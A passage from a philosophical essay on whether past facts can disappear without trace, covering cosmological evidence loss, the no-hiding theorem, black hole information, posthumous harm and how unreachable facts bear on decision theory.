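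Whether Cleland's optimism is justified in a given case depends on whether the traces are destroyed independently. Suppose an event leaves 50 traces, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving. If each trace's survival is independent of the others', the chance of losing all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that a single process destroys the whole site, the chance of total loss stays above 20 percent however many traces there were. A murderer who burns down the house is trying to destroy all the evidence at once in this way. Movements of the Earth's crust have done the same to evidence on the ocean floor, very little of which is older than 200 million years.

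The most extreme scientific example is the Big Bang. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) ask what astronomers could discover in the far future if dark energy stays constant. By then the Milky Way and its neighbours will have merged into one galaxy, and all other galaxies will have passed beyond the event horizon. Astronomers will not be able to infer the expansion from general relativity alone, because the inference assumes that matter is spread evenly through space, and they will see one galaxy surrounded by emptiness. They will be able to tell from the ages of their oldest stars that their galaxy had a beginning, but Krauss and Scherrer expect them to conclude that the universe is static, as astronomers believed around 1900.

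Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replies that the galaxy itself will supply new evidence. Encounters with the black hole at the Milky Way's centre are thought to throw out a star every 10,000 to 1,000,000 years, at speeds of roughly 1,000 kilometres a second or more. At a distance *r* from the merged galaxy, such a star has an acceleration of

−GM/*r*² + H²*r*,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the galaxy's mass and H is the expansion rate due to dark energy. Gravity weakens with distance while the outward term grows. They balance at *r* = (GM/H²)^(1/3), about 7.5 million light years for the mass Loeb assumes. Farther out the star speeds up, and astronomers could detect this from the changing wavelengths of its light.

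| Evidence today | What Krauss and Scherrer expect to happen to it | What Loeb offers in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Other galaxies moving away | They cross the event horizon within about 100 billion years, and their light later becomes too stretched to detect | Escaping stars that speed up as they recede |
| The cosmic microwave background | At 100 billion years it is about a trillionth as intense; later, gas in the galaxy blocks it completely | Light elements as indirect evidence of a hot early period |
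| Light elements from the Big Bang | Stars raise helium from about 25 to 60 percent of the mass and destroy most of the deuterium | Measurements in stars that contain few heavier elements |

Loeb also describes how to recover some of the earlier history. A galaxy settles at a density one or two hundred times that of its surroundings, so the astronomers could estimate how dense matter was when their own galaxy formed. Since expansion dilutes matter but not dark energy, they could infer that matter had once dominated. The two papers disagree most about the light elements, since Loeb's method needs stars uncontaminated by later generations of stars.

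The exchange shows how hard it is to establish that a fact will leave no trace. Krauss and Scherrer examined the evidence that cosmologists use now, and Loeb found another kind. In *The Big Bang, Modern Cosmology and the Fate of the Universe* (2010), Krauss recommends "cosmic humility", because present-day astronomers may be missing important evidence too. But the escaping stars would provide evidence only of the universe's general history, not of who had lived in the vanished galaxies.

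Krauss and Scherrer assume that astronomers who believed in a static universe would be wrong. If every trace of the Big Bang really had gone, Łukasiewicz would have to disagree, because the Big Bang would no longer be a fact that the astronomers could be wrong about.

### Whether an untraceable wrong still matters

Łukasiewicz's view has the alarming consequence that a murderer could improve the past by destroying the evidence. Suppose the poisoning has a utility of −100, the fatal fever has a utility of 0, and the nephew's diary is the last trace of his crime. For a realist, burning the diary leaves the utility of the past at −100. For Łukasiewicz, it turns the murder from a fact into a possibility. If a possible murder counts half as much, burning the diary raises the utility of the past from −100 to −50. This improvement would be real, unlike the gain of an agent that burned the log of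 a sealed box, which arose only because the agent's table of values was too coarse.

It would apparently be better for the victim too. Between 1942 and 1944, in Aktion 1005, the SS forced prisoners to dig up mass graves and burn the bodies to hide the killings. On Łukasiewicz's view, if every effect of those murders eventually disappeared, it would no longer be true that they had happened. It is very hard to believe that a thorough enough cover-up could help the people whose deaths it concealed.

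A defender could reply that no criminal can erase every effect, because a murder changes who is alive and who is later born. This removes most of the practical temptation, but it doesn't explain why complete erasure, if somebody managed it, would be good for the victim.

Markosian's rules avoid the problem in a better way. While the nephew is deciding whether to burn the diary, its contents settle what he did, and every route through that moment contains the murder. A utility function applied to complete routes therefore gives −100 whether he burns the diary or not. Dummett's anti-realist can say much the same, since the nephew has evidence of the crime when he chooses. The drawback is that, if the diary is burned, a historian who later wonders whether the aunt was murdered would be asking about something that is no longer true, and on Markosian's view the answer would be no.

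The wrong still matters even though the aunt no longer exists, because she was alive when the poison hurt her. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we are not there. Someone who thinks that nothing can harm the dead can still agree that the poisoning was bad for her, and it doesn't become less bad when the records disappear. The debate about posthumous harm is about whether concealing the crime harmed her further.

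Thomas Nagel's "Death" (1970) allows for such harm. Nagel thought that a man whose friends betray him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out, and that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) argues that the injury is to the person as she was while alive, and that nothing has to travel back in time to affect her. Pitcher wrote that if the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make it true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, if the aunt cared about being remembered truthfully, the later cover-up makes it true of her in 1826 that this wish will fail. Joel Feinberg adopted Pitcher's account in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he treats harm as a setback to a person's interests, some of which concern events after death.

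Ernest Partridge objected that interests cannot outlive the person who has them. Joan Callahan, in "On Harming the Dead" (1987), argued that the dead seem to us to be harmed because we think of them as they were when alive. In her view, other moral considerations can justify duties such as carrying out a will. Parfit's example of the stranger on the train raises a further doubt, since a person's life need not go worse when one of their wishes is not fulfilled.

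Whether or not the critics are right, the −100 stays the same, because it reflects what the aunt went through in life. The dispute affects only the value of the cover-up. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, the nephew who burns the diary makes the aunt's life go slightly worse, perhaps −105 instead of −100. Erasing the evidence then does the opposite of what Łukasiewicz hoped.

It is harder to say what the living owe to forgotten victims. In 1937 the philosopher Max Horkheimer wrote to Walter Benjamin that past injustice is over and "the slain are really slain". Benjamin answered in his notes that remembrance can keep past suffering from being finished. But remembering a particular person requires some trace of her, and nobody can now mourn the aunt as a murder victim. People can still acknowledge such victims as a group. If one in a thousand deaths recorded as fever was a poisoning, then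 a million such deaths include about a thousand murders, even if nobody can identify any of them. Tombs of unknown soldiers similarly honour people whom nobody can identify.

While evidence still exists, people have more specific duties, such as taking down testimony, marking graves and keeping documents. If someone finds the nephew's diary in an attic, keeping it is probably the last thing anybody can do for his aunt, though on Łukasiewicz's view it might be kinder to burn it.

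## Whether physics allows a fact to vanish without trace

Burning the diary might not destroy the evidence. The fire turns paper and ink into ash, smoke, heat and light, and all of these depend slightly on what the nephew wrote. If the laws of physics are reversible, the complete state of the world after the fire still determines the text.

Reversible laws never take two different states to the same later state, so the complete present state fixes the complete past state. An observer who could see the complete present state could therefore immediately tell apart any two presents, and with them any two pasts. The observer's predictive quotient would be the full set of states, with none merged.

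### Burning a diary made of one bit

Three bits, one each for the page, the smoke and the air, are enough to show where the information goes. The page bit is 1 if the diary contains a confession and 0 otherwise. The smoke bit starts at 0. The air bit is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fire swaps the values of the page and the smoke. The smoke then mixes with the air, and the mixing flips the smoke bit only if the air bit is 1.

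| Start (page, smoke and air bits, in that order) | After the fire | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 010 | 010 |
| 101 | 011 | 001 |
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 011 |

The page is 0 at the end of every row, but the four rows end in four different states. Repeating the two steps in reverse order restores each row's starting state. A rule that set the page to 0 and changed nothing else would send the first and third rows to the same state, which no reversible law can do.

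Someone who sees only the page and the smoke can't tell whether the diary contained a confession, because the smoke is 1 half the time either way. The air alone doesn't help either. But the smoke and the air differ exactly when there was a confession, so anyone who compares them can recover the fact. The information is now held in the correlation between two bits that each look random on their own.

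In *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*, Braunstein and Pati begin with a cipher that works the same way, Gilbert Vernam's one-time pad of 1917. A random key determines which bits of a message to flip. Claude Shannon later proved that the encoded message alone reveals nothing about the original.

### Unitarity and the no-hiding theorem

The quantum version of reversibility is unitarity. A closed system in state |ψ⟩ evolves to U|ψ⟩, where U preserves the overlap between any two states:

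⟨Uφ|Uψ⟩ = ⟨φ|ψ⟩.

The overlap of two states is 0 when some measurement could distinguish them with certainty, and its size is 1 when they are the same state. Unitarity keeps the overlap constant, so if a world with the poisoning and a world with the fever had an overlap of 0 in 1826, they have an overlap of 0 today. This rules out the assumption, made in the example of the aunt, that both pasts lead to exactly the same present.

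Braunstein and Pati ask where a quantum state goes when a process hides it from some system, so that the system's final condition doesn't depend on it at all. They prove that the rest of the world must then contain the whole state:

|ψ⟩ → Σₖ √pₖ |k⟩ ⊗ |qₖ⟩ ⊗ |ψ⟩.

Here |k⟩ is a state of the system that no longer shows any sign of ψ, and |qₖ⟩ ⊗ |ψ⟩ is a state of everything else. The numbers pₖ and the states |k⟩ are the same for every input, so any dependence on ψ must lie in the states of the rest of the world that accompany each |k⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so a superposition of two inputs produces the same superposition of these accompanying states. For every such superposition, the states accompanying different |k⟩ must have zero overlap. This is possible only if perfectly distinguishable inputs also leave the rest of the world in perfectly distinguishable states. An operation on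 the rest of the world alone can then recover ψ.

As *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) explains, when a quantum state is perfectly hidden, someone with access only to the environment can in principle always recover it. This is the no-hiding theorem, and it remains approximately true if the hiding is slightly imperfect.

The theorem applies to arbitrary quantum states, including superpositions, but a confession is an ordinary message and can still be hidden entirely in correlations, as in the three-bit example. The rest of the world also has many parts, and each may look random by itself. Braunstein and Pati give the example of quantum teleportation, which spreads a state over three subsystems. No single subsystem shows any sign of the state, but any two together contain all of it.

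### Why a real observer still loses facts

A historian cannot collect all the information that has spread into the rest of the world. In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, Hartle considers a millimetre-sized grain of dust in intergalactic space. About 10¹¹ photons left over from the early universe scatter off it every second. After about a nanosecond, the scattered photons' states are almost perfectly distinguishable for two positions of the grain a millimetre apart. Over two centuries, about 6 × 10²⁰ photons carry away information about where the grain was.

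They also leave at the speed of light. Hartle points out that it is already too late in principle to catch them unless somebody prepared in advance. Unruh and Wald (2017), in *Information Loss*, similarly describe a photon that escapes through a living-room window and never interacts with anything as "lost forever" to the person in the room.

Light that left the aunt's sickroom in 1826 is now about 200 light years away, and nobody who sets out today can catch it. Somebody farther out could still intercept it and send us a message. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the light will eventually be too far away for such a message to reach us.

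The traces that stay behind mix with everything else. The heat of the fire warmed the walls and then the garden, and a forecast has to average over many details nobody knows, like the air bit in the example. The average might still differ between a confession and a blank page, but so slightly that only the exact predictive quotient would treat them as distinct.

### Facts with many copies

The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed quantum Darwinism to explain why people can nevertheless agree about so much. Suppose a system can be in state 0 or 1, and each particle that bounces off it picks up a copy of the value:

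(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|0⟩|0⟩…|0⟩ → a|0⟩|0⟩…|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩…|1⟩.

Anyone who catches one of these particles can read off the value without disturbing the system, and people who catch different particles can agree on it. On Zurek's account, a classical fact is one that the environment contains in many such copies. A painting's position is a classical fact because light from the gallery lamps constantly copies it. The exact relation between *a* and *b* is not, because it shows up only in a measurement on the system and all the particles together.

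The copies make a fact redundant in the sense that natural latents require, but only for people who can access the copies. Visitors in the gallery during the theft could all have seen it. A century later, most of the copies have escaped as light or turned into heat, so quantum Darwinism is better at explaining why witnesses agree than what their descendants can find out.

Hartle defines a record as something in the present that makes it nearly certain that an event occurs at another time. A table of future eclipses is a record in this sense, but most records, such as craters and ink marks, concern the past, because forming a record usually increases entropy. He traces this asymmetry to the low entropy of the early universe.

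### One present with several pasts

Hartle also shows that working out the past requires more than present data. Let |Ψ⟩ be the initial state of the universe, P_d the operator that selects the part of a state compatible with present data, and P_α the operator for some earlier event. The probability of that event is

p(α | d) = ‖P_d P_α|Ψ⟩‖² / ‖P_d|Ψ⟩‖².

Predicting the future requires only P_d|Ψ⟩, the part of the state that fits the data. The formula for the past also requires |Ψ⟩ itself, and therefore a theory of how the universe began. This is consistent with unitarity because unitarity preserves the total state, whereas selecting the part that fits the data discards the rest.

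Even with such a theory, the same record can fit incompatible pasts. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box dies if an atom decays. Suppose someone opens the box and finds the cat alive. In one description of the past, the atom almost certainly did not decay. In another, the cat was certainly in a superposition of alive and dead. Each description is consistent by itself, but quantum theory doesn't allow combining them.

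Descriptions in terms of bodies, bottles and other everyday objects fit together into a single past, so Hartle's alternatives do not imply that the nephew poisoned his aunt in one past and not in another. The other pasts generally concern quantities unlike those people observe.

The past can also stop having a definite description. A magnet can split a beam of atoms according to a property called spin. While the beams are apart, quantum theory assigns each path a probability. If an experimenter recombines them and makes a suitable measurement, the two possible histories interfere, and the theory no longer assigns either path a probability.

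Łukasiewicz held that a past event ceases to be a fact when its effects run out, whereas in Hartle's examples a past becomes unavailable when somebody *recovers* information that would ordinarily be lost. To make the poisoning unavailable in this way, someone would have to collect the scattered photons and everything else it affected, and measure them together. Hartle imagines aliens attempting something similar, and says we would be unlikely to survive it.

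If nobody does this, quantum theory preserves the difference between the poisoning and the fever. Probabilities for alternative histories make sense only when the corresponding parts of the quantum state have almost zero overlap. Unitarity keeps that overlap the same, so the two histories remain distinct in the total state even after every readable record has gone.

### Where unitarity might fail

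Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, counts measurement and black holes among the most prominent and persistent puzzles in the foundations of physics. Either could be an exception to unitarity.

In textbook accounts of measurement, a superposition collapses to a single outcome. Two photons polarised at +45 and −45 degrees are perfectly distinguishable, but if a measurement makes both collapse to vertical polarisation, they end in the same state. A real collapse could therefore destroy information. Walleghem notes, however, that physicists have so far found no fundamental limit on where quantum theory applies, and several interpretations explain measurement without a physical collapse.

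Black holes are harder to dismiss. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that they slowly emit radiation and shrink. In his approximation, the radiation does not depend on the details of what fell in, so if the nephew threw his diary into a black hole, the hole would evaporate into the same radiation whether or not the diary contained a confession.

A pure state is the most complete description of a system that quantum theory allows, while a mixed state leaves some uncertainty about which pure state the system is in. A unitary process turns pure states into pure states. Hawking (1976) concluded that black holes break this rule, and introduced a new operator that takes mixed states to mixed states. If so, even complete knowledge of the final radiation would not reveal what had formed the black hole.

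Some physicists had suggested that the information is hidden in correlations between the radiation and the inside of the black hole. Braunstein and Pati's no-hiding theorem rules this out if Hawking's description of the radiation is accurate. So either unitarity fails or Hawking's description does, even for very large black holes.

### How the information could come out

Page (1993), in *Information in Black Hole Radiation*, calculated how much information the radiation would contain if unitarity holds. He treated the hole and its radiation as two parts of a system in a random pure state. While the radiation is the smaller part, it contains only about *m*/(2*n*) nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits), where *m* is the number of distinguishable states of the radiation and *n* is the number for the hole.

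The table shows the results of applying his formulas to a toy black hole that evaporates into 20 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Information here means the radiation's maximum entropy minus its actual entropy.

| Qubits emitted | Entropy on Hawking's account (bits) | Entropy if unitarity holds (bits) | Information in the radiation if unitarity holds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.0007 |
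| 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The entropy in the third column rises and then falls, a pattern now known as the Page curve. Almost no information comes out in the first half of the process. The information that comes out later is in correlations across all the radiation, so someone who examined the radiation in small pieces would find hardly any of that information.

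Decoding a black hole's early radiation could also take too long. Harlow and Hayden (2013, *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*) consider an observer who wants to decode it and then jump into the hole before the hole evaporates. The hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass and its lifetime as the cube, so an observer with *n* bits to decode has time proportional to *n*^(3/2). They conjecture that decoding generally takes time exponential in the hole's entropy.

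They also prove a result that supports this. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) explains that if every version of the decoding task could be solved quickly, quantum computers could quickly solve every problem in a class called SZK. Computer scientists expect some of those problems to be hard even for quantum computers. In the same lectures, a black hole with the mass of the Sun takes about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, while the decoding takes about 2^(10⁶⁷) years.

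The deadline applies only to someone who intends to jump into the black hole. Harlow and Hayden stress that a distant observer has all the time and memory needed to study the radiation.

An infeasible calculation can change the predictive quotient if it is part of a measurement, but not if it is only needed to interpret data already collected. Suppose a historian has a file encrypted with a public-key cipher that nobody can break. A confession and a blank page would have produced different files, so the quotient keeps them separate even though she cannot decrypt the one she has. With quantum radiation, she must choose what to measure before she has any data, and the decoding is part of the measurement. If every measurement she can complete gives the same probabilities for the confession and the blank page, her quotient merges them.

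### The 2019 calculations and the dissent

Page derived his curve by assuming unitarity. In May 2019, *Entanglement Wedge Reconstruction and the Information Paradox* and *The entropy of bulk quantum fields and the entanglement wedge* began a series of calculations that derive the falling part of the curve from gravity instead.

They rely on a formula for entropy that *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives as

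S = Area/4G + S_fields,

where G is the gravitational constant. One may count a region inside the black hole, called an island, as if it belonged to the radiation. The first term is then the area of the island's boundary divided by 4G, and the second is the entropy of the quantum fields in the radiation and island together. The correct answer is the smallest value this procedure gives. Early on, that is the value with no island, which grows as Hawking predicted. Later, the value with an island is smaller, and it falls as the hole shrinks.

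*Replica Wormholes and the Entropy of Hawking Radiation* (2019) explains where the islands come from. Calculating the entropy involves several imaginary copies of the black hole, and a quantum theory of gravity may have to include spacetimes that connect these copies. These connected spacetimes contribute very little at first but dominate at late times.

Unruh and Wald had argued two years earlier that information is probably lost. They regard the inside of a black hole as a sink for part of the quantum field, just as distant space is a sink for the photon that leaves the window. The field obeys its ordinary laws everywhere outside the singularity, and probabilities still add up to 1. They argue that preventing the loss before the hole becomes microscopic would require those laws to fail where gravity is still weak and the laws should work well.

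They also reply to the claim that information loss would violate the conservation of energy. Unruh constructed a model in which a system loses information to hidden spins that carry no energy, so the system's energy stays exactly the same. They allow one exception, in which the missing information emerges at the end in correlations with apparently empty space.

Unruh and Wald asked their opponents to explain how the information gets out and where Hawking's approximation fails. The later calculations are a partial answer, because they show how extra spacetimes change the entropy, but they don't show step by step how a diary's text gets out of the hole. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* adds that the results are clearest in models with fewer dimensions or with special boundaries, and that there are no laboratory data on the question.

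Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, describes a fairly precise proposal in which the radiation and what remains of the black hole encode the interior. The ordinary description of the interior then contains more states than really exist, but only an exponentially complex operation could reveal the discrepancy. He lists as an open question whether anyone can derive the proposal from a fundamental theory such as string theory.

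Geng (2026) argues in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* that islands require the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, to have mass. In the models, it gets this mass because the black hole is entangled with an outside system that has no gravity. As far as anyone can tell, the real graviton is massless, so it is unclear how directly the island calculations apply to black holes in our universe. The calculations have made recovery considerably more plausible than it was in 1976 but have not established it.

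### A universe with no outside

Some of the same methods suggest that a closed universe, one that is finite but has no edge, has only one possible quantum state. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025) review the arguments in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*. If the arguments hold, a complete description from outside would contain no differences, not even one between a poisoning and a fever.

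They solve this by including an observer inside the universe. They treat the observer as a classical system, already entangled with its surroundings, and copy it out of the universe in the mathematics. The rest of the universe then has roughly e^S distinguishable states for that observer, where S measures how many degrees of freedom the observer has. For a human, they estimate that the errors in this description are around e^(−10²⁴).

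Other physicists include the observer differently. In *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (2025), the number of states depends on the strength of gravity. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026), Nomura and Ugajin obtain stable predictions from the fact that an observer can access only part of the universe. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) reports "spirited debate" about the rules and describes the limit set by the observer's entropy as seemingly ad hoc.

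If one of these proposals is right, the "observer of everything" is impossible in a closed universe, and which differences a description contains depends partly on who is observing. That would be a better reason for merging than ignorance. But Harlow calls the proposals he discusses "still rather speculative", and accepts that our universe may not be closed or that the one-state arguments may contain a mistake. Even if the proposals are right, a limit of e^S would be easily large enough for a human observer to distinguish a poisoning from a fever.

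### Three grades of tracelessness

A fact can leave no trace for one observer, for everyone in some region, or anywhere in the world. Physics supports these possibilities to very different degrees.

| Grade | Example | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to one observer | A photon leaves through the window and never returns | Limited instruments, position or lifespan | Established; it happens constantly |
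| Lost to every observer in a region | Light from a fire passes beyond the distance from which anything can return | Light as the fastest signal, and a horizon | Established for the outside of a black hole while the hole lasts; for distant space, it depends on continued acceleration |
| Lost altogether | Two different pasts lead to exactly the same total state | A failure of unitarity | Not established; black holes and physical collapse are possible causes |

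The second grade can be temporary. No one outside a black hole can read a diary inside it, but the information in the diary may come back out in the black hole's radiation. If dark energy fades, light that now seems permanently out of reach may also become observable again.

The perfect exchange of paintings and the forgotten poisoning both belong to the first grade, and perhaps in time to the second. Even if black holes destroy information, the poisoning would reach the third grade only if the nephew threw into one the diary, the ash of anything he had already burned, and all the light that had left the sickroom since 1826.

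## Whether facts no action can change may be dropped

Even if physics preserves the difference between the poisoning and the fever forever, nobody alive can do anything about either. Nobody here can help or harm people in regions that no signal from Earth will reach, either. A practical person might say that a translated utility function may as well merge such cases, because an agent needs a utility function to make choices, and none of its choices can change these facts.

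For one common kind of utility function, the practical person is right, and the proof is short.

### When the unreachable part cancels

Let *x* be everything the agent's actions can influence and *y* everything they can't. Suppose the utility function is additively separable, so that it is a sum with one term for each part:

U(*x*, *y*) = u(*x*) + v(*y*).

Suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence about *y*, which means that P(*y* | A) = P(*y*) for every available action A. The expected value of v is then the same number K whatever the agent does. For any two actions A and B,

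E[U | A] − E[U | B] = (E[u | A] + K) − (E[u | B] + K) = E[u | A] − E[u | B].

As long as K is finite, it cancels from every comparison. The agent could change or delete v and still rank its actions in the same order, with the same gaps between them.

The colony's founder had three plans, with expected utilities of 0, 30 and 60. Suppose other people live in a region that nobody from Earth could ever have reached. Their lives are worth 1,000 in total if they flourish and −1,000 if they suffer.

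| Plan | Ignoring the distant people | If they have a 30% chance of flourishing | If they have an 80% chance of flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ship | 0 | −400 | 600 |
| Plain ship | 30 | −370 | 630 |
| Ship with workshop | 60 | −340 | 660 |

The workshop adds 30 in every column, so merging the distant people's flourishing with their suffering doesn't affect the founder's decision, even if the merged class gets a badly mistaken value. The colony was different because the founder's choice of ship changed its chances.

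The proof allows the agent to drop the value of *y*, but the agent may still need *y* to predict what its actions will do. In the earlier example of the painting behind the closed door, a guard costs 0.5 and raises the chance that the original stays by 0.09, which is worth 0.9. But a thief may have swapped the painting last year, in which case the guard would protect a copy. If the probability of an earlier theft is *r*, the guard is worth 0.9(1 − *r*), and the curator should hire one only if *r* is below about 44 percent. The decision depends on what happened last year, even though nobody can change it and the curator may care only about what hangs there from now on.

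### Values that are not a sum

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose ten people are alive today with a welfare of 6 each, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5. Ninety people lived in antiquity, and no evidence remains of whether their welfare was 2 each or 8 each.

| Welfare of each ancient person | Average without the child | Average with the child | Change in total welfare |
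|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.40 | 2.43 | +5 |
| 8 | 7.80 | 7.77 | +5 |

The child raises average welfare if the ancients were badly off and lowers it if they were well off. The couple's decision therefore depends on people who died thousands of years ago, although the child would have the same life in either case and would affect nobody else. Total utilitarianism avoids this because it adds welfare up, and the ancients' welfare contributes the same amount to the total whether or not the couple has the child.

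*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces this objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981. Derek Parfit later made the ancient Egyptians its standard example, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection.

Someone who accepts the average view anyway can still decide without knowing how the ancients lived. The couple should have the child if the chance that the ancients were badly off is above 52 percent. Merging the two pasts is harmless here as long as each class gets the right average, because the couple's choice doesn't change the odds. Leaving the ancients out is a mistake, because the child would lower the average of the ten living people from 6 to 5.91, and the couple would decide against having it however badly off the ancients had been.

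A more disturbing example builds on figures from Tarsney and colleagues. Ten people have a welfare of 10 each. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people with a welfare of 1 each lowers it to 8.5, so the average view ranks adding the one miserable life above adding the two good ones. If the original ten had a welfare of 0, the averages would be −0.09 and 0.17, and the ranking would reverse. The welfare of these ten would affect the ranking even if they lived beyond the cosmological horizon.

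Kalle Grill proposed averaging the welfare of people born at about the same time and then adding up these averages. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians then has no bearing on whether a couple today should have a child. But as Tarsney and colleagues point out, it would have had a bearing on whether a woman in ancient Mesoamerica should have one, though she had no means of knowing that Egypt existed. The welfare of people in galaxies too distant to contact would also bear on what couples should do now. Special relativity raises another problem for Grill's view, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which of two events came first if the events are far enough apart, so they could disagree about which people were born at the same time.

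The simplest way to avoid all such cases is to require that the value of adding a life never depends on lives it doesn't affect. With a few other plausible assumptions, this requirement leads back to a sum over lives, as in total utilitarianism. But total utilitarianism implies that for any population, however happy, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who can't accept it has a reason to let the value of adding a life depend on lives it doesn't affect, such as those of the ancient Egyptians.

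Valuing equality can break additivity too. Suppose a gift costing 1 would raise a village's welfare from 5 to 8, and each unit of inequality between the village and a distant population counts as a loss of 1. If the distant population's welfare is 5, the gift creates a gap of 3, so its net value is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1. If the distant population's welfare is 10, the gift narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so its net value is 3 − 1 + 3 = 5.

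An egalitarian can avoid this result by caring only about inequality between people who, say, trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Tarsney and colleagues think it plausible that a community's welfare should matter when deciding whether to add someone to it. This version of equality leaves out people with whom nobody here can ever interact.

Facts no action can change are harder to drop when a utility function values the survival of a kind of thing. Suppose a curator assigns a utility of 10 to the existence of at least one canvas by a certain painter. She can save the last known one at a loss of 3 units of utility. Another may survive in a wreck that nobody will ever reach. If the chance of that is *q*, saving the known canvas is worth 10(1 − *q*), so she should save it only if *q* is below 70 percent. A curator who valued each canvas separately could ignore the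 wreck.

### Risk and the unknown background

The proof also assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of the sum. Many people are more cautious and would rather save one life for certain than take an even chance of saving three. For them, unreachable facts can matter even if value is additive and their choice provides no evidence about those facts.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from a principle common to almost all decision theories, that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each payoff level and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, even though the second ticket pays more on heads.

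This seems to require very little. For example, a gamble might have an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Doing nothing is more likely to avoid causing a death, and the gamble is more likely to save lives, so neither dominates.

Now add a background payoff, an uncertain amount of value that exists whatever the agent does, with probability density β. Pick any total *t*. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts the total to *t* or above in cases where the background was less than 2 below *t*. If it fails, it pulls the total under *t* in cases where the background was less than 1 above *t*. The gamble therefore dominates doing nothing if, for every *t*,

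½ ∫ β(*b*) d*b* from *t* − 2 to *t*  >  ½ ∫ β(*b*) d*b* from *t* to *t* + 1.

The first interval is twice as long as the second, so the inequality holds if β never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of 3. This is true of a wide distribution whose tails thin out no faster than exponentially.

In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95 percent sure that the background is worth between −500 and 500 lives. A gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2 percent. Even a very cautious agent must therefore behave here almost like one that maximises expected value. The agent has more freedom with long shots. If the gamble might save 2,000 people instead of two, the thresholds are 0.025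 percent and about 0.3 percent.

Tarsney uses a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, to explain why the background should matter. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. Then Methuselah gets a box that will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years. The figures in the table come from the formula for that curve.

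| Chance of ending up with | 100 years for certain, no box | Gamble, no box | 100 years for certain, with box | Gamble, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 unhappy years | 100% | 100% | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| At least 100 happy years | 100% | 10% | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,000 happy years | 0% | 10% | 47.14% | 47.30% |

Methuselah could choose the 100 years without the box because they were guaranteed. With the box, nothing is guaranteed, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching every level, including 100 years.

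Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe has something like Methuselah's box. Nobody knows how many inhabited galaxies there are or how their inhabitants fare, and the size of the universe has no known upper limit. Someone's uncertainty about beings they will never interact with can therefore affect whether they must take a risk with lives here, which Tarsney admits is surprising.

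Replacing the distant galaxies with a single average would remove that uncertainty. If Methuselah treated the number in his box as zero, he would be back to the columns without the box, with no decisive reason to gamble. A Cauchy distribution has no average, so strictly no figure in the table would be correct. An independent background can make one option dominate another, but it can't undo dominance that already exists. One way to resist Tarsney's conclusion is to be cautious about the difference one makes rather than about the total. A rescuer who wants to be sure of having saved somebody can reasonably ignore distant galaxies.

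Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses distant events in a related argument. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than the certainty of any modest good. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. The usual way to avoid it within expected utility theory is to put an upper bound on utility.

Suppose utility rises by 1 for each good life, wherever and whenever it occurs, up to a maximum of 1,000. An agent can save five people for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving 100. If nobody else has ever had a good life, the gamble is worth 10 and the certain rescue 5. If 990 people in ancient Egypt had good lives, only ten more can count, so the gamble is worth 1 and the certain rescue still 5. The bound therefore makes the better choice depend on how many Egyptians had good lives, even though no action can change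 that number.

Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. Another drawback is that people who reject it must often rank options differently from how they know they would rank them with more information. Suppose Methuselah would prefer the certain 100 years if he knew the number in his box, whatever that number was. Stochastic dominance still requires him to gamble while he doesn't know it.

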